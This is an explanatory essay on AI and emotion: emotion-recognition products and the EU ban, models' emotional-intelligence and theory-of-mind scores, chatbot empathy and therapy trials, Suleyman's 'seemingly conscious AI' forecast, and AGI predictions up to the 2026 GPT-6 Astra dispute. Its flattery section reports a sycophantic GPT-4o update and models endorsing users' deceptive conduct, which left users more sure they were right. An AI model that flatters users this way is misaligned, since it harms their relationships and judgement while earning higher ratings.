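Microsoft had sold emotion recognition to other developers based on the common view that emotions are, in its words, "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions" (quoted by Barrett and colleagues). On 21 June 2022, it announced that it was withdrawing the emotion feature from its face service. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences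 hold across regions and groups of people, and privacy. Microsoft reserved the right to use the technology in accessibility tools, such as its app that describes their surroundings to blind people.

In the same year that Gartner had expected devices to know more about people's emotions than their families did, Microsoft, one of the largest suppliers, concluded that it shouldn't sell the feature to the public. Privacy was one of its reasons, so the decision doesn't prove that the software was useless. But Microsoft was giving up a product it already had, which makes its doubts about the science more credible.

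The European Union went further in its AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Act's preamble cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three standards Barrett and colleagues used. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. The ban has no accuracy threshold, so it would also cover more accurate software.

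The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret this narrowly, so an employer can't rely on it to monitor staff for stress or burnout. The Act counts only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, as emotion recognition, so the ban doesn't cover analysing the mood of a written message. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so drowsiness warnings for lorry drivers remain legal. A shop may use emotion recognition on its customers, subject to the Act's other rules.

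### Whether newer models read faces better

In 2020, Damien Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs, including Affectiva's and Microsoft's, on 937 videos of posed and spontaneous expressions. The programs identified the intended emotion in 48% to 62% of videos, and human observers did better overall. The best two programs were nearly as accurate as people on posed expressions, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous ones, as one would expect from Barrett's argument.

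General-purpose AI models have since taken over much of this work. In May 2024 OpenAI showed its model GPT-4o using a phone camera to describe a presenter as happy and cheerful. An ordinary phone did roughly what el Kaliouby had forecast for 2020, without a special chip, but only when its owner opened an app and asked. This was also about the easiest possible test, because the presenter was smiling broadly at the camera.

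*MME-Emotion*, a harder benchmark published in 2025, used more than 6,000 video clips, from laboratory recordings to less controlled scenes, to test 20 models that can process images, sound or both. The best model scored 39.3% for recognising emotions. This isn't comparable with the 62% from 2020, because the benchmark mixes eight tasks of varying difficulty. Models released since the benchmark was published may do better.

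A higher score on such a benchmark wouldn't necessarily mean that a model can identify what people feel. The benchmark's labels largely record what annotators saw in the clips, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating their mistakes. To test Gartner's claim, researchers would need spontaneous recordings from daily life, reports from the people in them of what they felt, and guesses from relatives who know the situation. Language models do much better on written questions about emotions, but those questions usually describe the situation, which a face alone doesn't show.

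## Chatbots measured against people on emotional intelligence

Psychologists who give language models written questions about emotions now often report that the models do better than people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) concluded in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that the models are "at least on par with, or even superior to, many humans" at social and emotional tasks. Mortillaro said in the AlphaGalileo press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* that models like ChatGPT "have emotional knowledge and can reason about emotions". Psychologists at Manchester and Durham made a similar claim about emotional support in CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*.

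These claims are about skill, but in August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running Microsoft AI, forecast machines that would seem to have feelings. He said he saw no evidence that they would really have any.

### Suleyman's forecast

*Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 19 August 2025) describes an AI that would talk about its inner life as convincingly as a person does. Suleyman wrote that developers could build one with existing technology plus some that would mature "over the next 2-3 years", which means by sometime between August 2027 and August 2028.

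He listed eight ingredients and thought two of them, fluent language and an empathetic personality, were already available. The other six were a long memory, a claim to have experiences, a sense of self, apparent desires, the ability to set its own goals and the freedom to pursue them. He expected developers to combine these through prompts and ordinary code, without training a model from scratch. He also insisted that such a system won't appear by accident, so his forecast is partly about what companies will choose to build.

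Suleyman called the arrival of such an AI inevitable, but he gave no test for it. In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds thought ChatGPT had at least some capacity for conscious experience. If "seemingly conscious" means that many people think so, the forecast was true a year before he made it. The forecast could easily fail if the system must have all eight ingredients and persuade people who know how it works.

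### Five tests written for people

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and her colleagues gave five tests that psychologists had designed for people to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, and the researchers compared the results with the published scores of the people on whom the developers had tried the tests.

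| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | Random guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name the emotion a situation causes | A theory of what causes each emotion | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name two mixed or successive emotions | Theory and earlier research on the signs of each emotion | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in distress | Experts' judgement | 25% | 52% | 78% |
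| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts in response to a setback | Lists of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with an upset colleague or client | A theory of conflict management | 20% | 45% | 75% |

On average the models got 81% and the people 56%. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%.

Here is an invented question in the style of the STEU: "Nadia has spent a week expecting to hear that a lump is cancerous. Her doctor calls to say it is harmless. Is she most likely to feel joy, hope, relief, pride or regret?"

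The answer key uses a theory that distinguishes emotions by the kind of event that causes them. The news is good, which rules out regret. It is certain, which rules out hope, and Nadia didn't bring it about, which rules out pride. Of the two remaining options, the theory says joy comes from getting something wanted and relief from escaping something unwanted, so the correct answer is relief. Someone who answers "joy" gets no credit, though plenty of people in Nadia's position would say they felt it. Someone who knows her might also expect her to be furious that the clinic made her wait a week.

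The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) rewards knowledge of which emotion words fit typical situations, and a language model can learn that from text. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study in which people rated a model's "wrong" answers to the STEU and found some reasonable. The paper also argues that naming an emotion correctly doesn't show whether the model would then do anything helpful.

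The management test is harder to pass by being nice. It has five strategies, with giving way at one end and standing firm at the other, and each is correct in four of the 20 situations. A test-taker who always gave way would therefore score 20%, the same as someone guessing.

### How large the lead really is

The gap between 81% and 56% probably overstates the models' advantage. The clearest problem is the GECo Regulation test, where people scored only six points above random guessing. Test-takers choose what they would think after a setback, such as a boss ignoring their hard work, and they lose marks if they admit they would blame the boss. A model has no such habits to admit to and can pick the sensible thoughts.

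The human scores also came from older, fairly narrow samples, such as 112 Australian undergraduates for the STEM. For another part of the project, Schlegel and colleagues gave the same tests, or short versions of them, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged about 62%. They got 69% on the short STEM, much closer to the models' 78% on the full version, though the short version may be easier.

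The published effect sizes, from 1.1 to 4.1 standard deviations, need similar caution because they are based on counting 60 runs of six models as 60 test-takers. Ten runs of one model resemble each other far more than ten people do, so these figures don't show where the models would rank in a human population.

Memorisation is another possible explanation, since the full lists of STEM and STEU questions are online. But the models did best on the GECo Regulation questions, which are under copyright and so less likely to be in their training data. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which people found about as difficult on average as the originals, though there were large differences on individual tests. People got 93% on its version of the STEM, which was too easy, and 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original.

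*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts Schlegel's findings with those of EmoBench, a 2024 benchmark on which models did substantially worse than people. Models seem to have an advantage on short, clearly written problems with a fixed list of answers, but Schlegel and colleagues warn that real conversations are often ambiguous and require inferring what people leave unsaid.

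### Hidden feelings and real replies

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested that harder skill on nine models. Their test has 480 questions in English and Chinese. Some ask about emotions that a person shows openly and others about emotions that the person hides. The models also wrote replies to people describing their troubles, and the researchers ranked them using head-to-head comparisons of those replies. These are some of the English results:

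| Model | Open emotions | Hidden emotions | Average on all questions | Rank for replies (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 38% | 57% | 7th |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 32% | 54% | 8th |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 23% | 47% | 1st |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 26% | 44% | 2nd |

Every model did worse on hidden emotions in both languages. In one example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the junior's emotion as hurt, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. Low scores alone don't prove that people would do better, because concealed feelings are hard for anyone to identify.

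The last two columns are stronger evidence against the claim that a high test score makes a good listener, because the two models that scored highest on knowledge of emotions wrote some of the least successful replies. In a Chinese example, a woman has cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a present, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese model, identified that contrast as what hurt her. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

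### Theory of mind and small changes

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want or believe. A standard test uses false beliefs. For example, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a child or a model has to say what Sam thinks is inside.

Michal Kosinski of Stanford published results on 40 such problems in 2024. To get credit for a problem, a model also had to answer several control versions correctly, including ones in which the character knows the truth. The best model, GPT-4, solved 75% of the problems, about as many as six-year-old children do. Earlier models solved 20% or fewer. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 equalled or beat the people on false beliefs and hints, but did worse at recognising when someone had accidentally said something tactless.

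The psychologist Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to the story could break such performance. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate. It made the same mistake when the story said that Sam couldn't read. A person who understands why the label misleads Sam would notice that it no longer does in these versions. The model seems to have followed the familiar pattern of the story instead.

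GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones can usually handle Ullman's changes, which have been public for years. A 2024 test called SimpleToM found a subtler weakness. In one of its stories, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, not knowing they are mouldy, and walks to the till. GPT-4o correctly judged what characters like Mary knew in more than 95% of stories, but correctly predicted what they would do next in only about half. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better. As in Lv's results, a model could describe someone's state of mind correctly without making good use of that knowledge.

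### Whose replies people find more caring

The best-known comparison of replies used 195 medical questions from the online forum Reddit. Clinicians read a doctor's answer and ChatGPT's answer to each question without knowing which was which. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic and 5% of the doctors', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. However, the doctors were volunteers whose answers averaged about 50 words, while ChatGPT's averaged about 200, so length may explain part of the difference.

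Later studies mostly agree. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reviewed 15 comparisons. Thirteen favoured AI, and two, both in dermatology, favoured people. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. All the pooled studies used ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4 and looked only at text, so doctors couldn't use tone of voice or pauses. The ratings also came from people standing in for the patients, not from the patients themselves.

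Trained crisis responders, like busy doctors, have fared worse than AI in this comparison. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who preferred the AI replies even when they knew who had written each one.

To find out why, the Manchester and Durham team ran five experiments with 1,233 participants, using replies from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Digital Trends' *AI is becoming the shoulder we cry on, and that worries me*. In one experiment, 390 people imagined situations involving anger, fear or sadness and read a reply without knowing its source. They found the AI replies more supportive than human ones for anger and fear, but not for sadness. The advantage came mainly from specific, realistic suggestions, and human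 replies with equally practical help did just as well.

This seems to conflict with the anniversary example, where GPT-5 offered suggestions and did badly. CNA mentions a 2024 study that may explain the difference, because it found that too many suggestions make people feel less heard. A list of options feels like a consultation, so it is less comforting than one manageable idea can be.

### What happens when people know it is AI

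People rate the same AI-generated reply as more empathic and supportive when they think a person wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports this result from nine studies with 6,282 participants. Some participants chose to wait longer for a human reply.

The penalty for an AI label is fairly small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, it was 0.27 standard deviations for empathy, and 0.26 when the label named both a human and an AI. That is less than a third of AI's 0.87 advantage in the medical review. The studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but the difference in size explains how AI replies can lose points for their label and still score higher than human replies, as they did in Ovsyannikova's experiments.

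People still tend to choose empathy from other people over empathy from AI. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had participants choose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first experiment, 152 people imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in the night. For each situation, they chose a deck and read a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human deck significantly more often, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they read.

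Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so those who liked AI contributed more of its ratings. This can't fully explain AI's higher ratings, because AI replies also did better in an earlier study that randomly assigned people to a source. In Penn State's *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026), Daryl Cameron notes that some people want empathy from AI. For the others, even a clumsy human reply may matter because someone took the trouble to write it.

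### Trials of therapy chatbots

Writing a good reply to an imagined problem is very different from helping somebody over weeks. Many young people already turn to AI for emotional support. CNA cites a 2025 American survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, in which 13% had asked an AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Among those aged 18 to 21, it was 22%.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In the trial, published in 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among depressed users, and the difference from the waiting list was about 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect.

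A waiting list is a weak comparison, though. People on it know they are getting nothing, while Therabot's users had attention, a daily activity and a reason to expect improvement. The trial can't separate those effects from the quality of the conversation, and it didn't compare Therabot with a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when there was a risk, which users of a commercial chatbot can't count on. The result is better evidence for a carefully designed and supervised program than for confiding in a general assistant.

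*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study that scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale used for human therapists. The chatbot did very well on empathy but had trouble adapting the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy to the individual. This fits the earlier findings, though it is roughly the opposite of what people expect from a machine. Warm sentences are common in the text that models learn from, but to choose the right exercise for one person, a therapist has to remember what that person has said and notice what isn't working.

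### Companions, loneliness and dependence

Short experiments suggest that talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Participants who used a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session.

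Results from longer use look less encouraging. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Across groups, people who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, depended on it more emotionally and spent less time with others.

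The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so their results can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people talk to chatbots more. Both could be true, if loneliness leads someone to a chatbot that then takes up evenings they might have spent with friends. To find out, an experiment would have to assign people to heavy use, light use or no chatbot, and follow them for many months.

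*Tool or Companion?* argues that simulated empathy is one of the main reasons people treat chatbots like humans. If so, the skill that the rating studies measure could also increase dependence on chatbots. A friend gets tired, changes the subject and sometimes needs help, whereas a chatbot is always available and needs nothing in return. That is comforting on a bad night but may make friends seem like hard work.

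### Flattery

People can like a reply that is bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

In a preprint later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some people discussed a conflict with a flattering model and others with one that disagreed more readily. The flattered participants became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated their model's replies higher and were more inclined to use it again.

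Cheng's participants gave higher ratings to the replies that did more harm. This weakens the perceived-empathy studies, which mostly ask readers how caring or supportive a reply seems. A man who describes shouting at his sister may most like a reply that says she deserved it, while a good friend would suggest that he call her. Developers who train models on users' ratings risk making the problem worse unless they measure what happens to people afterwards.

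### Which of the four abilities the evidence supports

The evidence differs greatly across the four abilities in the ability model. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a Russian version of the standard test of these abilities. The average person scores 100 on this test, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The researchers left out the section on perceiving emotions because it uses pictures that GPT-4 couldn't process well.

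| Ability | GPT-4's scores in three runs | Evidence from other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Not tested | Good for feelings stated in text, weak for hidden ones and single faces |
| Using | 85, 86, 88 | Almost none, and may not apply to a machine |
| Understanding | 117, 124, 128 | Strong on short written problems |
| Managing other people's emotions | 103, 108, 110 (with one's own) | Good single replies, one promising therapy trial, harm from flattery |
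| Managing one's own emotions | Included above | Knows the right answers, but may have nothing to manage |

A Northwestern University study adds some evidence on perceiving emotion. Three models rated how empathic the replies were in 200 text conversations. According to Dnews' *Όταν η AI μας «νιώθει»*, the models agreed with experts nearly as closely as the experts agreed with each other, and clearly more closely than ordinary people did. But recognising a caring reply is easier than noticing that the person it addresses is hiding something.

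GPT-4's low scores for using emotions are hard to interpret. That part of the test involves judging, for example, which mood would help with a particular task, and how an emotion compares with physical sensations such as warmth. A person can answer from experience, but GPT-4 had only other people's descriptions. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* objects to questionnaires that ask test-takers to describe their own emotional lives, on the grounds that a language model has none.

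Schlegel and colleagues see an advantage for models because people give worse support when they are tired or in a bad mood, while a model can do its best every time. The point has some merit, but models aren't perfectly consistent either. When Vzorin and colleagues asked GPT-4 every question three times, it changed its answer at least once on 22% of them.

All these models are at least a year old, and GPT-4 is much older. Newer ones would probably score higher, especially on written problems. It is less clear that they would flatter people less or be better for lonely users, because a company can improve a model's test scores without improving either.

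### Whether any of this bears on feeling

Researchers commonly separate cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. The tests in this section measure cognitive empathy. Schlegel and colleagues say their results don't address affective empathy.

Some researchers conclude that AI empathy is fake, and even deceptive, because nobody behind the words cares. Others, as Wenger and colleagues explain, think what matters is whether the recipient feels understood. Both can be right, since a reply can comfort someone even if its author feels nothing. But if someone is comforted because they believe the chatbot cares about them, and it doesn't, they have been misled.

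Suleyman argues that imitating the signs of consciousness doesn't produce it. He borrows the neuroscientist Anil Seth's comparison to a computer simulation of a storm, which doesn't make anything wet. The comparison holds only if feeling, like rain, takes more than processing information correctly. Adding takes nothing more, so a simulated calculator really does add. Philosophers who think feeling is like adding in this respect accept that a computer could feel, though they need not think that today's chatbots do. Those who think feeling depends on a living body agree with Seth. Test scores can't settle this disagreement, just as they can't settle the one over Searle's Chinese room.

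Asking the chatbot whether it has feelings doesn't help much either. A model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings could produce a moving account of sadness whether or not it felt any. A denial is equally weak evidence if the developer trained the model to give one. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 other researchers proposed in 2023 comparing how AI systems work inside with what scientific theories of consciousness require. They judged that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met many of the requirements.

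Suleyman thinks discussing the welfare of AI systems is premature and dangerous, because people may start campaigning for the rights of machines that feel nothing. The researchers he criticises reply that even a small chance of suffering deserves some precautions, given how many copies of a system can run at once. His employer, Microsoft, could sell AI more easily as a tool than as something with its own interests, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. His worry about false belief is better supported than any claim about machine feelings, because people already attribute experience to chatbots that have only a few of his eight ingredients.

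## Dates for human-level AI from company heads, sceptics and expert panels since 2015

Mustafa Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division when he forecast seemingly conscious machines, and many of the best-known recent dates for human-level AI also come from people who sell AI or the chips it runs on. By December 2026, four of these eight claims had passed their deadlines:

| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
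|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | November 2015 | AI beats people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition | 2020 to 2025 | Half succeeded |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | October 2023 | AI surpasses people in almost all areas | October 2033 | Open |
| Jensen Huang, NVIDIA | November 2023 | Software passes tests of normal human intelligence at a fairly competitive level | November 2028 | Open, arguably met |
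| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | The first AI agents join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Cannot be judged |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Failed |
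| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Open |

### The four that have fallen due

Zuckerberg told Fast Company that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to beat people at the main human senses, in which he included language and general cognition. By 2025, programs could sort photographs and transcribe clear speech about as well as people, and language models beat most people on many written tests. The claim failed on general cognition. GPT-5, one of the best models of that year, scored zero for storing new long-term memories under Hendrycks's definition of AGI. However, Zuckerberg had called this a goal, so he may not have expected to reach it on time.

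In 2024, Musk wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". He didn't define "smarter", but the claim failed on any ordinary reading, because models at the end of 2025 still couldn't do many jobs that average office workers do. He had been more cautious in 2022, when he expected AGI by 2029, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022).

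Amodei made his forecast about code in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying it would come true in three to six months. That October he said it had come true inside Anthropic. He may be right, but he hadn't limited the forecast to Anthropic, whose engineers presumably use its coding model more than most programmers do.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small independent scorecard, marks forecasts by Musk, Amodei and Altman as missed. This seems too harsh on Altman. He wrote that we "may" see agents join the workforce in 2025, and companies did start using coding agents that year. He didn't say how much the companies' output had to change, so nobody can show whether he was right.

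Only one of the five forecasts the ledger has settled came true. It was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so with 35 points out of 42. This was also the only forecast of the five with a test that somebody else had already written. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence of how often AI forecasts come true in general.

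### The dates still open

Between December 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis moved his earliest date for human-level AI from about 2030 to 2028, and his latest from about 2035 to 2029. So he became much more certain as well as more optimistic. What he estimated in between is less clear. Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026) notes that, according to one profile, he said earlier in 2026 that it was three to five years away, while other outlets cite longer ranges from that January and February.

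He has also proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is a good test of original thought, but it requires ability far above human level in the ordinary sense, since almost nobody alive would pass.

In an April 2026 interview, according to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said AI still falls short of human level because models don't keep learning from new experience, lose track of details over long tasks, and make basic logical mistakes. His date therefore assumes that researchers will solve these problems within about three years. More work on known methods may be enough, but they may need a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict.

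Amodei's claim from January 2025 will almost certainly fail if cooking and plumbing count as tasks, but it is at least possible if he meant work that people do at a computer. Son's claims are harder to score because nobody has a unit of intelligence to check them with. He said that AGI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity put together, and a year later he forecast a machine 10,000 times smarter than a person by 2035.

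Huang has kept his date for AGI but changed his definition of it. In 2023 he defined AGI by performance on tests, according to Find Way's blog post *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026). Language models now pass so many exams that he could fairly claim this prediction came true early. But when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, they were discussing an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and there was no well-known example of one. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, points out that recent research papers had reached the opposite conclusion.

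### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang again declared that AGI had arrived, this time without defining it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been a little more careful at the launch, saying that people might look back in a couple of years and conclude that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

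The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. He accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question by corporate decree. He also argued that Astra's progress in areas such as programming doesn't show general ability, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

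OpenAI does have a definition. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company didn't formally claim in its launch materials that Astra meets this standard. The published results suggest that it doesn't:

| What the test measures | Astra's score |
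|---|---|
| Very hard research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 98% |
| Building software attacks (ExploitBench) | 100% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% |
| Realistic office tasks (Agents' Last Exam) | 59.3% |
| Completing business processes across several programs (AutomationBench) | 41.4% |

Astra does almost perfectly on the mathematics problems, though few people could solve any of them, but fails more than half the time on business processes that many office workers handle every day. A machine can therefore be far better than people at some valuable work and still be unable to do most of it.

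The obvious next check would be GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of real workplace tasks. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported on 28 October that OpenAI still hadn't published a GDPval result for Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own version, which covers 44 occupations, and Astra ranked well below where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had ranked. That drop is hard to reconcile with the arrival of a machine that does most jobs better than people, although a lower rank can partly reflect better competitors.

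### Two scores on the same benchmark

Supporters of the AGI claim mostly cite the game-like benchmark ARC-AGI-3. When the non-profit ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it compresses long conversations so that they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and running costs for each level of reasoning effort, including these three:

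| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The amount of effort matters a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. This suggests that Astra can work out nearly all the games, but often loses what it has learned when it can keep only its own notes. More effort also costs less, because the model needs fewer moves to finish.

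The standard harness treats every company's model the same way, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

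Kamradt nevertheless refused to call Astra AGI, which is consistent with ARC Prize's definition. Under that definition, an AGI must be able to learn everything that people can, just as efficiently. The benchmark tests this only in closed environments with fixed rules, where the same move always has the same effect. Learning to run a restaurant, by contrast, takes months, the rules change, and the manager can't start over after a mistake. Kamradt's colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

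OpenAI's changes to its numbers didn't help its credibility. A draft that journalists received before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, for maximum and high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the better run. Other changes are harder to explain. The page gave Astra's rate of made-up answers as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI also lowered the FrontierMath score it listed for a rival from 87.8% to 78%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed the changes on companies repeating tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest score.

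Forrester makes the opposite complaint, that critics keep raising the bar. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but in September he judged Astra by a list of ten much harder tasks from a bet he had made. Forrester has a point about the list, but its terms were public almost two years before Astra, so Marcus didn't invent them to exclude Astra.

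### Gary Marcus's bets

In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI wouldn't be able to do three of five things by 2029: follow the story of a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and convert written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Other people raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk hadn't replied when Wadhwa and Marcus wrote about it. In April 2024 Marcus offered Musk another bet, for $1 million, that AI wouldn't be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

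Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. Under the terms they published on 30 December 2024, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They kept four of the five tasks from 2022 and dropped the cooking task because Brundage knew less about robotics. The new tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

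Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten tasks in their bet are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what anyone can do. A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six. To reach the required eight, it would also have to do two of the hardest four, which are apparently the books, screenplays, discoveries and proofs. Most people would score no more than four, so the bet is a poor test of human-level AI, even though both men call success strong evidence of generality.

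Brundage accepted odds of ten to one. He donates $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus donates $2,000 if Brundage wins. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to take such a bet:

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91

But both have promised to donate the money whatever happens, and the winner only chooses where it goes. The odds show that Brundage was confident, but not necessarily that he would risk $20,000 at 91%.

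Marcus is clearly ahead in the bet, with about a year left. On the day of Astra's launch, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the bet's ten tasks. Three days later he conceded that Astra might do one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The video game and proof tasks look closest to being met. Astra learns ARC-AGI-3's small games quickly, though these are much simpler than most commercial games. The proof task is strict, since a system must convert all 20 sample papers, but AI systems already produce proofs that pass a computer's check.

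His other predictions are more mixed. At the start of 2025 he predicted, contrary to Musk's claim, that AGI wouldn't arrive that year, and he was right. His best-known miss is the March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and deep learning has improved greatly since. The essay's claim that deep learning systems would remain unreliable has held up better. On Artificial Analysis's own test, Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

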